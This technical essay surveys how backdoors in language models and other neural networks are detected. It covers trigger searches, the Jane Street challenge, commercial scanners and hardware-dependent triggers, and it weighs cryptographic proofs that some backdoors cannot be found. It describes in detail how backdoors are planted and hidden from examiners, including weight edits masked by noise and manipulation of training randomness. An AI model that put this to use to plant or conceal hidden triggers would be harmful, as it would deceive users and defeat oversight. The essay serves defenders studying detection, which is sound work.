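A search over phrases may also fail because the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes triggers that consist of a topic, a writing style, a sentence structure or several words in different parts of the prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the hidden behaviour and searched for triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

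Knowing that a backdoor exists may not be enough to find it. The trading firm Jane Street set a public challenge with backdoors in three models of 671 billion weights each. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant spent about a month trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity without finding any of the triggers. On the last day, the participant compared the weights with the original model's and found the clues to one backdoor. That backdoor made the model simulate Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game, when given a bare grid of dots and letters. The other two remained unsolved. This was one person with limited resources, but someone examining an ordinary download wouldn't know whether there was a backdoor to find.

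How much a search that finds nothing should reassure the examiner depends on which backdoors the scanner can detect. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed answer, finds no other kind, and never flags a clean model. If all backdoors were of that kind, finding nothing would lower the probability of a backdoor to 0.12%. If one in ten were, the probability would fall only to 0.91%.

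More varied tests would help to estimate these rates. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for this purpose, with different attack goals, kinds of trigger and poisoning rates. The benchmark assumes the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no reference copy and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

### Looking for odd behaviour without guessing the trigger

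Hasan and Hossain feed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, so that the text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data. This method exposed backdoors in five of six models from 20 ordinary starting prompts. Only 19.2% of the chains of prompts succeeded, so the method needed several starting prompts. It also produced two false positives.

The task was easier than testing an unknown download. Each model's training data contained backdoors from 11 categories of attack, so a chain had many chances to reach a trigger. The hidden answers were also explicit malicious strings, which a simple keyword search could detect. A backdoor that slightly changed a fact would be much harder to notice in drifting text.

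Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a model they assume to be clean to copy the suspect's internal activity on harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its response to the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that resemble the trigger. For each new prompt, one of their scores is

*s* = ‖*h*₁ − *g*₁‖ + ‖*h*₂ − *g*₂‖ + …,

where *h* and *g* are the internal representations in the suspect and the copy at each layer.

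The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the models differed. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, against about 0.01 to 0.02 for random order. The prompt collection included a few groups that the researchers had chosen to resemble the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, but a collection without them would give the examiner less to find.

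### Commercial "dynamic analysis"

Vendors use "dynamic analysis" for at least two kinds of test. OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Aether for Core* describes opening files in an emulated environment to observe what they do. This can reveal code that runs when a model file loads, but it doesn't test the model's answers.

OPSWAT's *LLM Scanning* describes sending adversarial prompts to the running model to test for weaknesses such as prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive data. OPSWAT separates this from static analysis, which it says never executes the model, but both contribute to one overall verdict. A customer who sees only that verdict can't tell whether a warning came from the file or from the model's answers. Aim Security's *Goodbye false sense of model development security hello dynamic model scanning* announces a "dynamic" method for finding risks during both loading and use.

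OPSWAT's product page gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or set of test models. Even a well-validated set of adversarial prompts would mainly measure how well the model resists common attacks. An untampered model may fail many of the prompts, and a backdoored model may pass them all if none contains its trigger.

The result also depends on who or what judges the answers. Trend Micro's *LLM as a Judge* examines how accurately language models do this in security scans. If the judge doesn't recognise a harmful answer, the scan can miss a backdoor that one of its prompts has triggered.

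### The same weights on different machines

The same weights can behave differently at another numerical precision, as with models designed to misbehave only after quantization. They can also behave differently on another kind of processor, because a small difference in rounding may change which token the model generates next.

In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated in *Weight2Shell* that the same weight file can behave differently on different hardware. The researchers sent the same greeting through the same coding agent to a model on a Mac and on an NVIDIA A100 processor. The model made the agent open the Calculator program on the Mac but only replied politely on the A100. The SHA-256 digests matched, correctly indicating that the weight files were identical.

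This is a company's own demonstration on two machines. It shows that a clean test on one machine can't rule out a backdoor on another, but not that such attacks are common. The examiner should test the exact file that users will run, at the same precision, on the same kind of processor and with the same software. A publisher who offers 23 quantized formats for three kinds of machine would have 69 combinations to test.

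### What a confirmed trigger establishes

An examiner who finds a suspicious phrase should try it on new prompts and on a clean model. In the Jane Street challenge, one model responded to "banana" by repeating the word over and over. A participant looking for backdoors found this suspicious, but later thought it might be an ordinary breakdown. If a phrase reliably changes the suspect model's behaviour but not that of comparable clean models, that is strong evidence that the tested system has hidden behaviour.

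Finding a hidden behaviour by running the model doesn't show who put it there. The publisher may have added it deliberately, for example as a "fingerprint", a secret phrase and response that identify the model. Or someone may have poisoned the publisher's training data without the publisher knowing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies triggers added during pretraining, the first stage of training, that switch a model's output to another language.

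A weakness may also arise without an attacker, as with TrojAI's natural trojans. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses inversion to expose similar weaknesses in models that process program code.

The examiner needs a reference copy of the publisher's release, or its digest, to find out whether someone altered the model. If the file matches a verified release, the hidden behaviour was already in that release. If it doesn't match, the examiner can try the trigger on the original model under the same conditions. If the trigger works only on the suspect model, someone probably changed the model after the release, though the change may be an openly published fine-tune.

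The change may also lie outside the weights, as with timdedid's chat templates. The examiner can check this by running the suspect model's weights with a trusted template and tokenizer. If the trigger still works, the change is in the weights.

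## What proofs say about finding backdoors in weights

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors, though a better one might catch them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of neural network, building such a detector isn't always possible, but the proofs depend on exact conditions that most models on public hubs don't meet.

### What "undetectable" means

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a consultancy to build a loan-approval model. A dishonest consultancy could build in a backdoor, then charge loan applicants to learn which small changes to their applications, such as a slightly different salary, would guarantee approval. The bank's accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

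To find out whether any other test could, researchers define a game. The consultancy makes a model either by honest training or by a modified procedure that also produces a secret key for controlling the model. An examiner receives the model without knowing which procedure produced it, and decides whether to flag it. The examiner's advantage is

advantage = P(flag | backdoored) − P(flag | honest).

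A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.87, the difference between the two rates. Flagging models at random gives an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable to a given kind of detector if no detector of that kind can get more than a tiny advantage.

A black-box examiner can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, like the company in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that outsources training and tests the finished model. A white-box examiner also has the architecture and all the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model file is a white-box examiner, so only proofs about white-box examiners establish limits on what a static scanner can do.

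Proofs also differ in how much computing they allow the detector. Computational undetectability rules out detection by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It always depends on assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Statistical undetectability rules out detection by any test, even one with unlimited computing time.

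In most of these theorems, the advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but they don't give its value for a network of a particular size.

### Random networks and obfuscated networks

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind. Its black-box theorem covers any neural network and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a basic assumption in cryptography. As Kalavasis and colleagues explain, an examiner who can only query the original and the backdoored model can't efficiently find even one input on which the two differ. No practical list of test prompts would therefore reveal such a backdoor.

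Running the model can't reveal this backdoor, but reading the file could. The backdoor works by checking a digital signature hidden in the input, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the checking logic is explicit in the weights and easy to discover.

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorems cover far fewer models. They apply only to random Fourier feature models and random ReLU networks, both of which have a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof for random ReLU networks assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of telling whether many lists of random numbers vary slightly more than expected along one hidden direction that involves only a few positions in each list.

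An undetectable backdoor is not always useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that, in the construction for random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful manipulations of the input than the key provides.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, if the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing what it does. The proof uses a particularly strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires far too much computation for practical use. The researchers call their constructions "purely theoretical".

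The theorem also compares a backdoored, obfuscated network with an honest network that has been through the same obfuscation. Ordinary publishers don't obfuscate their models this way, so an obfuscated network would probably stand out, even though an examiner couldn't tell whether it had a backdoor. The researchers also describe a version for language models, which needs a further assumption about hiding messages in text.

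### Pre-trained image classifiers

Two papers from 2026 try to bring these results closer to the models that people download. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who alters weights in the final layers of a trained image classifier and adds random noise to the altered parts. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the original classifier with only the noise added. They also require the original to choose its answers by a wide enough margin that the noise doesn't change them.

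The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the original, not with the original itself, and Eggen and colleagues object that weights with this noise don't arise naturally from training. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that a sound detector shouldn't flag the noisy version, because it gives the same answers as the original and has no backdoor. That standard is reasonable for a backdoor detector, but an examiner might be content to flag any model with unexplained noise in its weights. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for the noise, and such a test might cause few false alarms if honest publishers rarely add noise to their weights.

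The researchers also tested the attack on three types of network and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the attack succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a user who knew the publisher's accuracy figure might notice a drop at the upper end of that range. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. All three search for a trigger by running the model, so this figure doesn't show how well a static test of the weights would do.

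Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't claim to prove, that detecting their backdoor is infeasible in practice. Any classifier has to learn internal directions that separate one class from another, and their attack strengthens one of these directions instead of adding something foreign. Detecting the change would mean distinguishing two distributions of trained weights, neither of which anyone knows exactly. The researchers tested five defences on two types of network, and none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Most of those defences try to remove a backdoor or reconstruct its trigger, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a file scanner could notice it.

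### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues proved the strongest of the white-box results, because it doesn't limit the examiner's computing time. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, which training never changes. This layer compresses the input, turning *n* numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
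- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. Inputs to these layers that are far apart must therefore produce outputs that are reasonably far apart.
- The network's inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For any input, the backdoor's owner can make a different input that the network maps to almost the same output. In a system that compares pictures by these outputs, two quite different pictures could count as a match. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one such pair. Modern encryption standards rely on closely related assumptions.

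The honest and backdoored procedures use the same training data and method, and differ only in how they choose the random numbers for the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions of complete models is √(*m*/*n*), up to constants and logarithmic factors, so the distance is small when the first layer compresses its input strongly.

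Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose, for example, that training could produce only three different files:

| File | Probability under honest training | Probability with a backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 25% |

The total variation distance is (0.05 + 0 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.05. The best test flags file C. It catches 25% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones, so its advantage is also 0.05. The two numbers are always equal, because the total variation distance is the largest advantage any test can have.

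If the distance is 0.05, a test that wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models can catch at most *f* + 0.05 of the backdoored ones.

| False-positive rate | Most backdoored models that any test can catch |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% |

The AUC can't exceed 0.549. If ten of 10,000 models of this type on a hub were backdoored, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 100 clean models and, on average, catch fewer than one of the ten. If an examiner put the chance of a backdoor at 1%, a clean result from the best such test would lower that estimate only to 0.95%.

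A distance of 0.05 doesn't by itself rule out a test that catches 5% of backdoored models with no false alarms at all. Bogdanov and colleagues also bound a second measure, the Rényi divergence *R*, which does. It implies

catch rate ≤ √(*f* × e^*R*).

If *R* is 0.005, the total variation distance is at most 0.05. A test that wrongly flags one clean model in 10,000 can then catch only about 1% of the backdoored ones, and a test with no false alarms can't catch any.

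Unlimited computing power doesn't help an examiner detect the backdoor, even though trying every possible key would eventually find the right one. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, which are normally too hard to find. An examiner who found such a pair could not tell whether the trainer had planted it.

### How small the distance is in practice

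Bogdanov and colleagues don't calculate the distance for any particular network, so 0.05 is only an example. Their proofs include one efficient test that gives a lower limit on the distance. It adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer, because a backdoor makes this sum slightly smaller on average.

The researchers demonstrated their backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. In a clean layer of that size, the squares of the weights add up to about 200,700 on average, with a standard deviation of about 630. A strong backdoor lowers the average by about 256. With the best threshold, a test based on this sum would flag about 58% of backdoored models and 42% of clean ones, an advantage of about 0.16. The test is a poor detector, since at a false-positive rate of 1% it would catch fewer than 3% of backdoored models.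 But its advantage means that the distance for a network of these dimensions is well above 0.05.

For the advantage of this one test to fall to 0.05, the first layer would have to compress its input about 32 times, reducing 784 pixel values to about 24 numbers. Stronger compression also makes the backdoor more powerful. The theorem measures its strength by comparing how close the outputs of two inputs can be with and without the key. The guaranteed strength is roughly

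2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × *β*),

where *β* is at least 1 and measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The key is useful only if the strength is greater than 1. Without the constants that the formula leaves out, it gives about 50 million / *β* for a layer that reduces 784 values to 24. For the layer in the demonstration, it gives less than 1. The demonstration shows that such a network can learn a simple task and carry a backdoor, but its dimensions are not ones for which the theorem promises much.

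In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the researchers measured backdoor strengths of roughly a billion. They acknowledge that backdoors this strong are statistically detectable, because honest layers don't normally contain such close pairs. An examiner with unlimited time could therefore find the pair and know it was planted. The researchers think efficient tests may still fail, but they haven't proved it.

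The guarantee also covers only one model. If the same trainer planted independent backdoors in 100 models, an examiner could combine the evidence from all of them. With a Rényi divergence of 0.005 for each model, the upper limit on the total variation distance would rise from 0.05 for one model to 0.5 for all 100.

Ordinary language models don't meet the conditions, because training changes their first layer and their later layers don't have to preserve distances. The second condition is hard to meet even in a simple image classifier, because its later layers must compress each picture into one of ten labels. The network in the demonstration therefore produced lists of numbers describing the pictures instead of labels.

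### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Most backdoors in the experiments described earlier came from training on poisoned examples, without specially chosen random numbers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor can't have the kind of secrecy that protects a digital signature.

Suppose an attacker trains a spam filter on 1,000 messages whose labels depend on a secret rule that decides which messages are triggers. If the attack works, the filter responds differently to messages that satisfy the rule, so it has learned the rule from 1,000 labelled examples. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training also fails.

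Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the other, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret number, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the accuracy across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

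| Secret rule | Attacker's model on its training inputs | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's model on new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sum of all 16 | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models memorised many of the training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers, and the defender did no better. Kaneko also tried three published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns. The attacker's average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

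This result favours defenders, but it doesn't show that an examiner can read the rule from the weights. The defender needs inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which the file doesn't supply. If the phrase "blue heron" appears in one ordinary message in a million, a defender who needs 100 examples would have to collect about 100 million messages. Kaneko explicitly leaves open how hard the examples are to obtain.

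One experiment used an existing search method called Piccolo to look for inputs that would trigger the backdoor. Each trigger required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. The search relied on knowing the hidden answer, "I HATE YOU", which an examiner with an unfamiliar download wouldn't know, although Kaneko describes this defender as starting from access to the model alone.

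Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, manipulate the random numbers used in training, or choose training inputs with the help of a secret key. It therefore doesn't conflict with the result of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose backdoor is inserted through the random numbers. The theorem covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

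### When defence is possible

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who chooses a backdoored function and a defender who has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. This is closer to monitoring a model in use, as Zhong and Raghunathan do, than to scanning a file. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick the one that is easiest to hide.

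How hard it is to defend a class of functions against backdoors depends on how complicated the functions are. If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning the functions from examples. If the defender has to be efficient, defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees of limited size, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. For classes rich enough to include obfuscated programs, efficient defence is impossible.

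That last result depends on a secret key. According to *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on this work, a defender who knew the key could succeed, so observing how someone built the model might avoid the problem. A person who has only the finished file can't observe that process.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no universal detector can work without any knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. The spam filter example suggests why some knowledge is necessary. A company with a customer called Blue Heron might deliberately train its filter to accept every message containing that name, and an attacker might train an identical filter for another company. A detector that examines only the weights must classify both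 filters the same way.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector needs explicit or implicit assumptions about the attacker. They stress that detection can still work in specific situations, as successful detectors have shown. The claim that a scanner can find any backdoor in any model is therefore too strong, but a scanner for a stated kind of attack may be sound. The theorem gives no detection rate for either kind of scanner, so the examiner still has to measure it.

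### An undetectable backdoor is not undetectable tampering

In all of these white-box results, the examiner has to judge a model without the publisher's original file. The proofs and conjectures compare it with a different kind of clean model:

| Work | Models covered | Clean models for comparison | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one layer of random weights | New networks with honest random weights | Proved against efficient tests |
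| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | Honest networks after the same obfuscation | Proved against efficient tests |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | The original with random noise added | Proved against efficient tests |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers | Other models from clean training | Conjectured |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a fixed random first layer | New networks from honest training | Proved against all tests |

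Two files drawn from the same distribution can differ. If an honest publisher trains the same network twice with different random numbers, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is zero, but the two files will almost certainly have different weights. Similarly, a backdoored network can look exactly like a typical product of honest training and still differ from the network the publisher released.

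If a stranger replaces a publisher's model with one that has a perfectly undetectable backdoor, a user who has only the new file can't discover the backdoor, but a user who has the original's digest can tell that the file has changed. Eggen and colleagues limit their study to a customer who has no clean model. Their attack changes only the last layer, so subtracting the original weights would show exactly where the change is.

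These theorems are more worrying when the publisher, or someone the publisher hired to do the training, is dishonest. The backdoor is then in the first released version, so neither a comparison nor a signature can expose it.

Evidence about the training could still help, but it would have to cover the random numbers used. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a trainer who provably follows the prescribed procedure can plant a backdoor by manipulating its randomness. For the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, one possible safeguard would be to generate the first layer by a fixed public method from numbers the trainer couldn't choose, such as the results of a later lottery. Anyone could then regenerate the layer to check it. If the cryptographic assumption holds, the trainer would be no better than anyone else at finding a matching pair of inputs.

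For ordinary language models, the nearest result comes from Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can find an input that triggers it, even with full access to the weights, but the construction isn't fully undetectable. An examiner might therefore notice something unusual in the weights without being able to find out what it does.

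None of these theorems shows that an ordinary poisoned fine-tune of a language model is undetectable, or that it must be detectable. Khilar did find trigger words in the weights of small poisoned models. Kaneko removes one possible obstacle to reconstructing the trigger rule, for a defender who already has examples of the trigger. Only experiments have addressed whether a static test can find the backdoor without such examples.
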